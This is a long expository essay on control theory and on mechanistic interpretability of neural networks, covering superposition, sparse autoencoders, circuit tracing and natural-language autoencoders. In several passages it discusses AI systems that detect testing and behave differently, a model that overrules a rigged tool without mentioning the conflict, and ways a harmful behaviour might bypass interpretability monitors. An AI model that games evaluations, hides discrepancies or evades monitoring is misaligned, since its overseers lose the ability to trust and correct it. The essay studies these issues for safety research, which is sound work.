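The third theorem, the internal model principle, describes a model that the controller does contain. Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved it in 1976 for linear systems whose rules don't change over time, assuming that the disturbances and the target follow a linear rule of their own. The theorem applies to stable controllers that bring the error to zero and keep doing so when the system's parameters shift slightly. Any such controller must use feedback from the quantity it regulates, and its feedback path must contain a copy of the rule that generates the disturbances and the target.

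The disturbance in the example is constant, so d(t+1) = d(t). Once the room is on target, the controller's equation reduces to the same rule, u(t+1) = u(t). The controller's output u settles at (0.5r − d)/b, so each value of d has its own setting. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) gives a version for systems with finitely many states, in which the controller's dynamics become a faithful copy of the outside world's whenever regulation is perfect. Its familiar case is the integrator in standard industrial controllers, which adds up past errors as this controller does.

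A controller without such a copy misses the target. If the designer used u(t) = k·(r − x(t)), which depends only on the present error, then with b = 1 and k = 0.2 the room would settle at 11.4 °C. A larger k would help, but even the largest that keeps the room stable would leave it just short of 17 °C. A controller with a copy fully corrects only for disturbances that the copy matches. If d rises by 0.1 at every step, the original controller (with b = 1) eventually keeps the room half a degree too warm, and removing this error requires a second integrator.

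The theorem therefore requires the controller to contain a model of the outside influences, but not of the room or the heater. It also concerns perfect regulation, and many purposes need much less. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) review the assumptions behind the more abstract versions and find one of them hard to justify. They also spell out that the environment in these theorems runs on its own, with no input from the controller or the system under control, which is a reasonable assumption for the weather outside a house.

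### Partial control and total control

meanderingmoose used the whirlpool to argue that partial control is as hard as total control, and that control from outside stays inexact without a complete model. The room is a counterexample to both claims. The controller works from outside and has no model of the mechanism, yet its error goes to zero. A similar arrangement might hold the whirlpool at 3 cm, with a camera to measure the width and a motor to move a gate upstream. It would work if opening the gate reliably made the whirlpool wider over some range and the flow settled after each adjustment. A complete model is necessary only for someone who has to choose the rock in advance and then walk away.

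Interconnection does make control harder, but it does so as the number of things to be controlled goes up. Take two rooms, each with its own unit and its own controller, and suppose that a fault in the ducts makes each unit affect the other room twice as strongly as its own:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5·x₁(t) + u₁(t) + 2u₂(t) + d₁

x₂(t+1) = 0.5·x₂(t) + u₂(t) + 2u₁(t) + d₂

If the second unit stays at a fixed setting, the first controller has b = 1 and works well with k = 0.2. If both controllers are on, they fail for any positive k they share. When room 1 is too cold and room 2 too warm, the first unit turns up and mostly warms room 2, while the second turns down and mostly cools room 1. This widens the difference between the two temperatures, because b is effectively −1 for that difference.

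The fix is to connect each thermostat to the other room's unit and lower k to 0.1. The designer has to know which unit heats which room to find this fix, so controlling both temperatures requires knowledge that controlling one did not. Premise 3 is therefore false as a general statement about control.

Control could still require understanding in neural networks, if every change to one behaviour disturbed all the others. The example shows a milder form of this problem, since the controller holds room 1 at 20 °C by adjusting u₁, which affects room 2 twice as much. Partial control requires less knowledge because it leaves everything else uncontrolled, so a single thermostat is not enough for people who want to change one behaviour and leave the rest alone.

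### What feedback takes for granted

The thermostat works because it can measure the temperature. AI developers can measure many things, such as how often a model solves a programming task or how often people prefer its answers. Training is feedback of the same kind, with the loss as the error and the learning rate in place of k. But developers cannot measure honesty directly. They have to use a stand-in, such as what human raters believe to be honest, and feedback then drives the stand-in to its target whether or not the model becomes more honest.

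Feedback also acts only after something has gone wrong. Conant and Ashby called regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior". In their example, a centre in a cow's brain raises heat production only once the blood has cooled. But when cold air hits the skin, the nervous system reacts to the cause before the blood temperature drops. Developers can still correct an AI system after it gives a rude or mistaken answer, so feedback suits most everyday faults. It doesn't suit a failure that removes the chance to correct anything, which is Yudkowsky's case of the first critical try. To act before the error, the controller has to detect its cause, and for a deceptive model that could mean looking inside.

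For advanced AI, the most doubtful assumption is that the system does not interfere with the measurement. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, but someone holds a candle near it so that it reads 5 degrees too high. The controller will keep the room at 15 degrees, while every record shows perfect regulation. An AI system would itself cause this kind of error if it could tell when it was being tested and behaved differently then.

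None of the three theorems deals with a system that adapts to its controller. Conant and Ashby call the system the regulator's "opponent", but its states occur with fixed probabilities whatever the regulator does. In the internal model principle, the disturbances don't depend on the controller.

Gradual change in the system is a smaller problem. Conant and Ashby note that if the system's statistics drift slowly, the best regulator is still a mapping, but the mapping has to change with them. The single thermostat keeps working without adjustment when b changes slowly anywhere between 0 and 2.5. So premise 5, that a learning system's concepts always change, wouldn't by itself defeat feedback control, although sudden change or change that reversed the effect of the controls would.

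### Limits on prediction and proof

People sometimes cite theorems about computation for the opposite side, as evidence that nobody could ever control or verify an intelligent program. One such argument starts from computational irreducibility, physicist Stephen Wolfram's term for the property of a system whose future can't be predicted faster than by running it step by step. Irreducibility would give a formal meaning to meanderingmoose's fallback position that direct constraints are "computationally infeasible".

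But irreducibility limits the prediction of every detail, which control seldom needs. If the outside influence on the room flickers between 3.9 and 4.1 in a sequence that no shortcut can predict, the temperature still ends up and stays within half a degree of 20 °C when b = 1 and k = 0.2. This is because the bound depends on the size of the flicker, not its order. Irreducibility also doesn't stop developers from running a copy of a network on an input to see what it does. They lose this option when the outcome depends on a long exchange with the outside world, which they can't run in advance.

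Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what can be verified about programs. For any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

A perfect checker for the property "never prints the launch code" could be used to find out whether any program P finishes. Someone could write a new program that runs P silently and prints the code once P finishes, then run the checker on it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for all programs whether they finish, so no such checker can exist.

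Some programs can be verified even though no general method works for arbitrary ones. Anyone can verify that a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" never prints the launch code. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. Developers don't have to verify every possible program, because they can refuse to use the ones for which they have no proof.

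For many neural networks, the relevant obstacle is the number of possible inputs rather than the theorem. An image classifier with a fixed number of layers always finishes after the same number of steps, so in principle someone could check it on every input. But there are about 10^1,888 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel, far too many to check. A guarantee that covers all of them has to come from reasoning about the weights, and how feasible that is depends on how a trained network arranges what it has learned.

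## Why the inside of a trained network is hard to read

A trained network would be easy to read if each neuron stood for one thing people have a word for. Researchers could then label the neurons one at a time and follow the connections between them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that image networks reliably contain such neurons for curves, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models.

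### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Suppose a neuron in the cat recogniser is active for whiskers and also for tartan blankets. A researcher can't tell from its activation which of the two is in the photo. Switching the neuron off to make the network ignore blankets also makes the network worse at detecting whiskers. Premise 3 of the 2020 argument, on partial control, assumes this kind of entanglement.

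Networks also spread a single piece of information over many neurons. This is less of an obstacle, because a researcher who knows the right direction can read the information with a probe. If a layer had no more features than neurons, and their directions were independent, a change of coordinates would separate all the features exactly. The researcher would still have to find those coordinates, and there is no clue to them in layers that don't apply a function to each neuron separately. Someone could scramble the coordinates of such a layer and undo the scrambling in the next layer's weights without changing the network's behavior.

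Elhage and colleagues attribute polysemantic neurons to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. The features then can't each have their own neuron, even after a change of coordinates.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, but the network needs three features, for whiskers, wheels and water. It can give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

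whiskers (1, 0), wheels (−0.5, 0.87), water (−0.5, −0.87)

Both neurons are now polysemantic. The first neuron's activation goes up for whiskers and down for wheels or water, while the second's goes up for wheels and down for water.

The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. A function called ReLU then turns negative values into zero.

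| Features present | Readout (whiskers, wheels, water) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Whiskers and wheels | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is active, it is recovered exactly, because all the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. When two are active, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, so the next layer receives the same input as if none were active.

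Whether this is a good arrangement depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each feature is either absent (0) or fully present (1), independently of the others, and is present with probability p. The squared error is 0.5 when two features are present and 3 when all three are, so the average error is

0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The network could instead give whiskers and wheels a neuron each and always guess the average, p, for water. Its average error would then be p(1 − p). If each feature is present in 5% of photos, sharing has an error of about 0.004, compared with 0.048 for dropping water. The two methods have the same error at p = 1/3, and at p = 1/2 sharing has more than twice the error of dropping water. Rarely active features can therefore share space with little error, because the errors arise in the few cases where the features coincide.

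The triangle comes from the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. Earlier researchers had suspected superposition, but this work demonstrated it in small networks trained on artificial data. Each network had to squeeze a list of features x into fewer numbers and then recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the directions of the features, and b is a set of adjustable offsets. In one experiment, the networks had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without ReLU, superposition never helped, and the network stored only as many features as it had dimensions.

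Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which makes sharing much easier. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far their toy-model results would apply to real networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights, was a good way to adjust the amount of superposition in toy models.

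### How a sparse autoencoder works

A researcher who looks at the two neurons from outside doesn't know the three directions, or even that there are three. Even a researcher who knew the directions couldn't tell from the activations alone which features are active. The activations (0.5, 0) could come from whiskers at half strength, or from whiskers at full strength with wheels and water both at half strength. To choose between these, the researcher has to assume that few features are active at once.

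A sparse autoencoder builds in this assumption. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations h of the first. Its encoder turns h into a long list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from the list:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training minimises the loss

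L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ zᵢ

The first term is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. The second term penalises the total strength of the features in use, and α sets how heavily. In the example, both explanations of (0.5, 0) reconstruct it perfectly, but the penalty is 0.5α for the first and 2α for the second, so the loss is lower for whiskers alone. A popular variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest features.

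Even with the right dictionary, the encoder can make mistakes. If it reads the triangle as the next layer did, then when whiskers and wheels are both present, each comes out at half strength, and the reconstruction is only half as long as it should be. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) argues that the usual encoders are too simple for their task, and tests one that refines its output in five passes.

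Autoencoders also fail to reconstruct some of the activation. Nelson and colleagues trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 4,096 features, on a layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. With every activation vector scaled to length 1, the average squared error was 0.15 to 0.18. The error alone doesn't show whether the missing part is noise or features that the autoencoders lack.

### Different dictionaries for the same network

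If a network has one true set of features, two autoencoders trained on it should find the same set. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then paired up the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity between its directions was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder, where 1 means the directions are identical.

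For Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features per dictionary, 42% of features were shared. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per dictionary, 30% were shared. With nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their features, longer training increased the proportion, and it was higher for autoencoders with the penalty term than for TopK ones.

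Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to fragments inside longer words. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to list all of a model's features and check that none of them is dangerous, because a single dictionary may lack a dangerous one. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of what the model actually uses.

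The result also affects how researchers can test whether representations change. The network in this experiment was frozen, so all the disagreement came from the autoencoders. Two dictionaries trained separately at different stages of a network's training would therefore differ even if the network had not changed in between. This is one reason to train a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both stages at once.

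### How much better tools could help

Some of the disagreement comes from training on too little data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For Google's Gemma-2-2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens strictly matched only 2% of the reference features, while one trained on 50 million matched 29%. Yet even the autoencoder trained on the smallest sample reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found stable features.

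Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the dictionaries were smaller and features only had to match in the decoder. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to punctuation or pieces of words. Deleting unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than deleting stable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features.

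Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions differed. Suppose a network represents hue as a circle in a plane. One autoencoder might cover the circle with six directions, and another with six directions halfway between those. Both sets describe the same real plane, and the choice of directions within it is arbitrary. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) traces such redundancy to standard autoencoders' assumption that every feature is a single direction. A tool designed to find planes could remove this source of disagreement between runs.

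The strongest case for a single correct dictionary is *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026). They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed dictionary and that inputs combine the features in enough different ways. They prove that no other dictionary can describe every input with fewer than K features, and that any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least 2K. Someone who always sees a tree beside a pavement might shorten their dictionary by using one word for both, but would then need a second word meaning "without the pavement" to describe a tree in a field.

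Peng and colleagues tested their theory's prediction that larger autoencoders keep the common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. They used two models that turn a text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 reappeared in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072. Between 26% and 59% reappeared in autoencoders trained on different texts, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method.

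These results are consistent with Paulo and Belrose's if autoencoders mostly agree on common features and differ on rare ones, although Paulo and Belrose did find some frequently active features that only one run had learned. Agreement on common features would be only partly reassuring for safety, because a feature that marks an attempt to deceive a tester might well be rare.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't prove that such features exist. An experiment by Nelson and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. On artificial data built from 4,096 known directions, two runs of their best autoencoder identified almost the same features as active (an overlap of 0.997, where 1 is a complete match). On real Pythia activations, the same design had an overlap of only 0.375. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower overlap mainly to the difficulty of training the autoencoder.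 But real activations may also not be sums of a few fixed directions, in which case better training would not eliminate the difference.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that no method based on reconstruction alone can separate two features that always occur together in the data. More training can't remove this limit, so the researcher needs other data or an experiment that changes one feature without the other.

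### Thousands of explanations for one small network

An explanation of a network has to identify its features, the computation they perform, and which parts of the network perform it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation passes the usual tests. They used networks small enough to check almost every candidate explanation.

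The researchers' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

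A single neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of its two inputs are on. The neuron computes OR if 1 and 2 both count as "true", and AND if only 2 does. Both interpretations fit the activations, and the choice between them determines which algorithm the rest of the circuit seems to carry out.

Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places that matched their intermediate steps. They tested each match by swapping activations between inputs and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

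As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. These are toy networks, and the authors say their results may not extend to large language models.

### When there is no single correct description

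A network's weights are its one complete description, and rival explanations of how it works are all summaries of them. If two explanations predict different results for some intervention, an experiment can show which is wrong, so better tools would reduce the number of rivals. No tool could choose between explanations that agree about every possible intervention, because they are different ways of saying the same thing. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. This ambiguity is permanent, but it hardly matters for control, because either explanation would correctly predict what an intervention does.

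Studies disagree about which kind is more common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examined Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights and found that varying the inputs while keeping the task the same produced circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a network's size that some very different ones must produce nearly the same output. The small differences that remain don't matter if the right answer scores clearly above the others.

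*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, varied seven choices that a careful analyst could reasonably make either way. The resulting circuits differed and were not functionally interchangeable. In that case, the analyst's choices affect the explanation of the network, and anyone who relies on a single circuit could be wrong about the network.

Several parts of a network can also do the same job. Quanta Magazine describes models with many independent clusters of components that do exactly the same thing, and others in which the remaining parts take over when researchers switch one off. An explanation that names only one of these parts may be accurate but still useless for removing the behaviour. For example, a researcher who disabled the circuit for Siamese cats might find that the recogniser still accepted them.

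An explanation of one network may not carry over to another either, even if the two behave identically. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 small networks to report whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All were 100% accurate, but the smallest group of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that such internal differences are why networks that perform equally well in training can behave differently in new situations. If they are right, developers can't choose between such networks by their test scores and will have to look inside each one.

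## How far researchers have got in explaining trained networks

How much of a trained network researchers can explain depends mostly on its size. For some very small networks, they can write out the whole algorithm and check it against the weights. For the models behind commercial chatbots, they can trace part of how the model produced a single answer.

### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known complete explanation in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They studied small transformers, the kind of network that language models use. These had a single layer and learned addition modulo 113, in which numbers start again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. There are only 12,769 possible sums. The networks first memorised the sums in their training data and did badly on the others. Much later in training, they quite suddenly learned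 to do the others too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

By then the network had an algorithm, which treats each number as a position on a circle. If k is a whole number and w = 2πk/113, the number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa). To add b, the network turns this point by the angle that belongs to b, using a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

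A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer c and picks the highest:

score(c) = Σ cos(w(a + b − c))

The sum runs over several frequencies w, each with its own weight, which the formula leaves out. A cosine is at most 1, and it equals 1 when the angle is zero, so the correct answer gets the highest possible score at every frequency.

A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from its neighbours. With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the numbers on either side score 0.998. The study's main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5, and an answer one too high would score about −2. An answer eight too high would score nearly 1 at frequency 14, but only 1.4 in total.

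Nanda and colleagues found the circular patterns in both the weights and the activations, and the formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When they deleted the key frequencies from the computation, the network failed, but deleting everything else slightly improved its performance.

Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it had formed at each stage of training, and they found that it had been growing gradually while the test results were still poor. According to a follow-up study, *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the memorised answers act as noise that hampers the general algorithm, and performance jumps when training clears them away. In meanderingmoose's terms, the jump was emergent only for an observer watching the test results.

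Also in 2023, however, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks trained with different settings could learn a different algorithm for addition. These networks take the midpoint between the two points instead of turning one point by the other's angle. The midpoint's direction from the centre gives a + b, though it may be flipped to the opposite side, which the network has to correct. But when a and b are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and the signal is weak.

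*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that transformers had used between three and eight frequencies, while simpler networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 here. The paper argues that all these solutions are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. If so, whether two networks "do the same thing" depends on how abstractly they are described, and someone who wants to edit the weights needs the more detailed description.

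### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation would be most valuable for safety if it covered inputs that nobody has tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this by using explanations to prove how accurate a network is. They trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest number from a short list. There are about 16.8 million lists of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a network on all of them would prove its accuracy without any explanation, but each extra number in the list would multiply the work by 64.

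An explanation of how a network works allows a shorter proof that its answers are correct. Suppose a network that finds the largest number in a list does so by attending most to that number and copying whatever it attends to. From the weights, a prover can calculate how much more attention a larger number gets than a smaller one, and how much the rest of the network could interfere at worst. For lists where the advantage exceeds the interference, the network must be right, so the prover doesn't need to run it on them.

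Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies for proving that a network reaches a minimum accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and the guaranteed accuracy was closer to the real accuracy when the explanation was more faithful. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. Researchers have to assume that each error does as much damage as it could, and over several steps these worst cases add up until the proof guarantees very little. This was already a problem in networks with one layer, and large language models have dozens of layers.

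### Training networks that are easier to read

Ordinary training does nothing to keep a network's connections few or tidy. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) therefore trained language models on computer code while forcing almost all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections.

One task was to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. The network's circuit for this has one neuron that responds to any quotation mark and another that distinguishes the two kinds. At the end of the quotation, the attention mechanism uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the output. To check this, the researchers fixed every part of the network outside the circuit at its average value. The network still closed the quotation correctly,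 but it couldn't when they removed the circuit instead.

Another circuit works out how many brackets to close by averaging a signal over the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a long text would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and they were right. Their explanation let them predict when the network would fail, which doctors using chloroform and the crew at Chernobyl could not do for the systems they controlled.

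These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits for the same tasks in ordinary networks of similar quality. Like the Breakout networks that GPT-6 Astra wrote out directly, the sparse models suggest that a network doesn't have to be opaque. But the circuits cover only a few simple tasks that the researchers chose, and most of what the models do remains unexplained. The sparse models also needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models with the same abilities, and the researchers struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, so for now no company would train its main product this way.

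### Tracing a single answer

A large language model performs many tasks, so researchers at Anthropic explain one answer at a time. Their method, published in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), produces a diagram called an attribution graph.

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It reads what enters the neurons of each layer and uses a small number of active features to predict what these neurons, and those in all later layers, will put out.
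2. They run the model on one prompt with the transcoder in place of the neurons. The AI company Goodfire, in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, explains that they can also add back whatever the transcoder gets wrong, so that every layer still produces its original output.
3. They hold the model's attention fixed, meaning the pattern by which it moves information from one word to another. This makes the direct effect of one feature on another easy to calculate.
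4. They draw an arrow for each effect, remove the weak ones and work out what the remaining features stand for. According to the documentation of *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version, the arrows can start from features, from input words or from the transcoder's errors.

Researchers can then set a feature to a different value and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses an attribution graph to trace a reply by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model replied 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still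 reading the problem, so it had computed the answer before it called the tool. The reply depended on both the model's own answer and the tool's, but more strongly on its own.

This explains why the model gave its answer, but not why it failed to mention the conflict. Many graphs explain less. Anthropic's researchers estimated that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. In the original study's 18-layer model, the transcoder without corrections gave the same next word as the real model only about half the time. The original method also takes attention as given, so it can show what information moved between words but not why.

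A graph may also misrepresent the steps a model takes to reach its answer. Suppose a model infers "Texas" from "Dallas" in one layer and "Austin" from "Texas" in a later one. Because a cross-layer transcoder can write directly to later layers, a single "Dallas" feature could supply both "Texas" and "Austin". Training penalises active features, so it favours this shortcut over a separate "Texas" feature, and the graph would show Dallas leading straight to Austin. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy network whose true computation is known, and gives preliminary evidence of it in real language models. A researcher who relied on such a graph would predict the model's answers correctly but might miss the intermediate step.

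### Words the model is ready to say

Researchers can also look for the intermediate steps directly. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) describe a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate how a slight change in the activations would affect the words the model produces from that point on, and average this over 1,000 texts. The result is a matrix J. An activation vector h then gives a score to every word in the model's vocabulary:

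scores = W · norm(J · h)

W is the matrix that the model uses to turn its last layer into words, and "norm" is a rescaling. Because J is an average over many texts, the top-scoring words are those that h generally makes the model more likely to output, even if the model never outputs them in this text.

When the model processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the corresponding new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached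 the top of the lens's list in successive layers.

Only about 25 of these words are active at any moment, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, but they have a disproportionate effect on the model's reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each hidden step without using the lens, then split it into the part the lens can read and the rest. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest, which made up most of the representation, did so in 28%, or in 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading to the readable part.

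They call this small set of concepts a workspace, after a theory of how the human brain makes information available for speech and reasoning. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything. Hugging Face's *J-Space* is a small independent check that reproduces an example on an open model.

In one experiment especially relevant to control, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. When asked what language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. The model evidently uses other representations of the language for writing.

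This result counts against the premise that partial control is as hard as total control, because the researchers changed what the model reported without changing its writing. It also suggests that editing a model's concepts may not be enough to control it. Replacing "deceive" with "help" in the workspace might change what a model reports about its plans but not what it does.

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the workspace would be enough to catch a dangerous model. A harmful behaviour strongly reinforced by training might become automatic and bypass the workspace, as writing in Spanish does. The lens can only identify concepts that have a single-word label in the model's vocabulary, and the researchers sometimes can't make sense of its output. They also don't know what causes a concept to enter the workspace.

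### Descriptions in plain English

A list of words shows which concepts are present but not how they are related. Natural-language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, produce whole sentences. One copy of the language model receives an activation and writes a short text about it. A second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

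This reward doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary texts, because without this step some runs drifted into gibberish that still improved the reconstruction. They measured quality as the share of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Training on summaries brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models, the largest of which was Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of these models.

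The descriptions contain real information. While Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet about a hungry animal, the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote it to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the second line then ended in "mouse" or "house". An early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had inferred early on that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training data and found English translations of foreign-language questions paired with untranslated answers.

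In 10 of 16 evaluations, the method's descriptions also indicated in more than 5% of transcripts that the model believed it was being tested. In seven of those ten, the model's output never mentioned this. The researchers can't check the descriptions against the model's actual beliefs, but the measure fell when they steered the model away from the idea of a test.

The descriptions are also often false. For a text on Korean history, one named a chronicle that the text doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for general themes and to trust a detail more if it recurs. They also note that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence, because the model that writes the descriptions is itself a black box. When Opus 4.6 overruled the rigged tool, the descriptions mentioned deception, but only as Opus 4.6 wrote down the answer. The researchers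 took this as a sign that it had noticed the conflict, though a less careful reader could easily have concluded that it had planned to deceive.

### What the reconstruction score misses

Training a natural-language autoencoder penalizes a false detail in a description only if the detail makes the reconstruction worse. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) measured how often details affect the reconstruction, using an autoencoder that its developers had released for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. The autoencoder's reconstruction score was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from its descriptions, had another language model change each one to a false alternative, and reconstructed the activation from the altered description.

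The score fell by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the claims. The share was 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10 and 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02. Dingeto calls the result a lower bound, because the test is not very sensitive. In a control where he knew that the activation contained a topic, a related test recovered it only 28% of the time. But even if the true share were several times higher, most of the specific claims would make no difference to the score.

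The score came from the general subject instead. It was still 0.75 when Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions, but fell to 0.04 when he blanked out the words that carried their content. Probes could recover little of the missing detail from the activations, so the describing model may have had no access to it and made something up.

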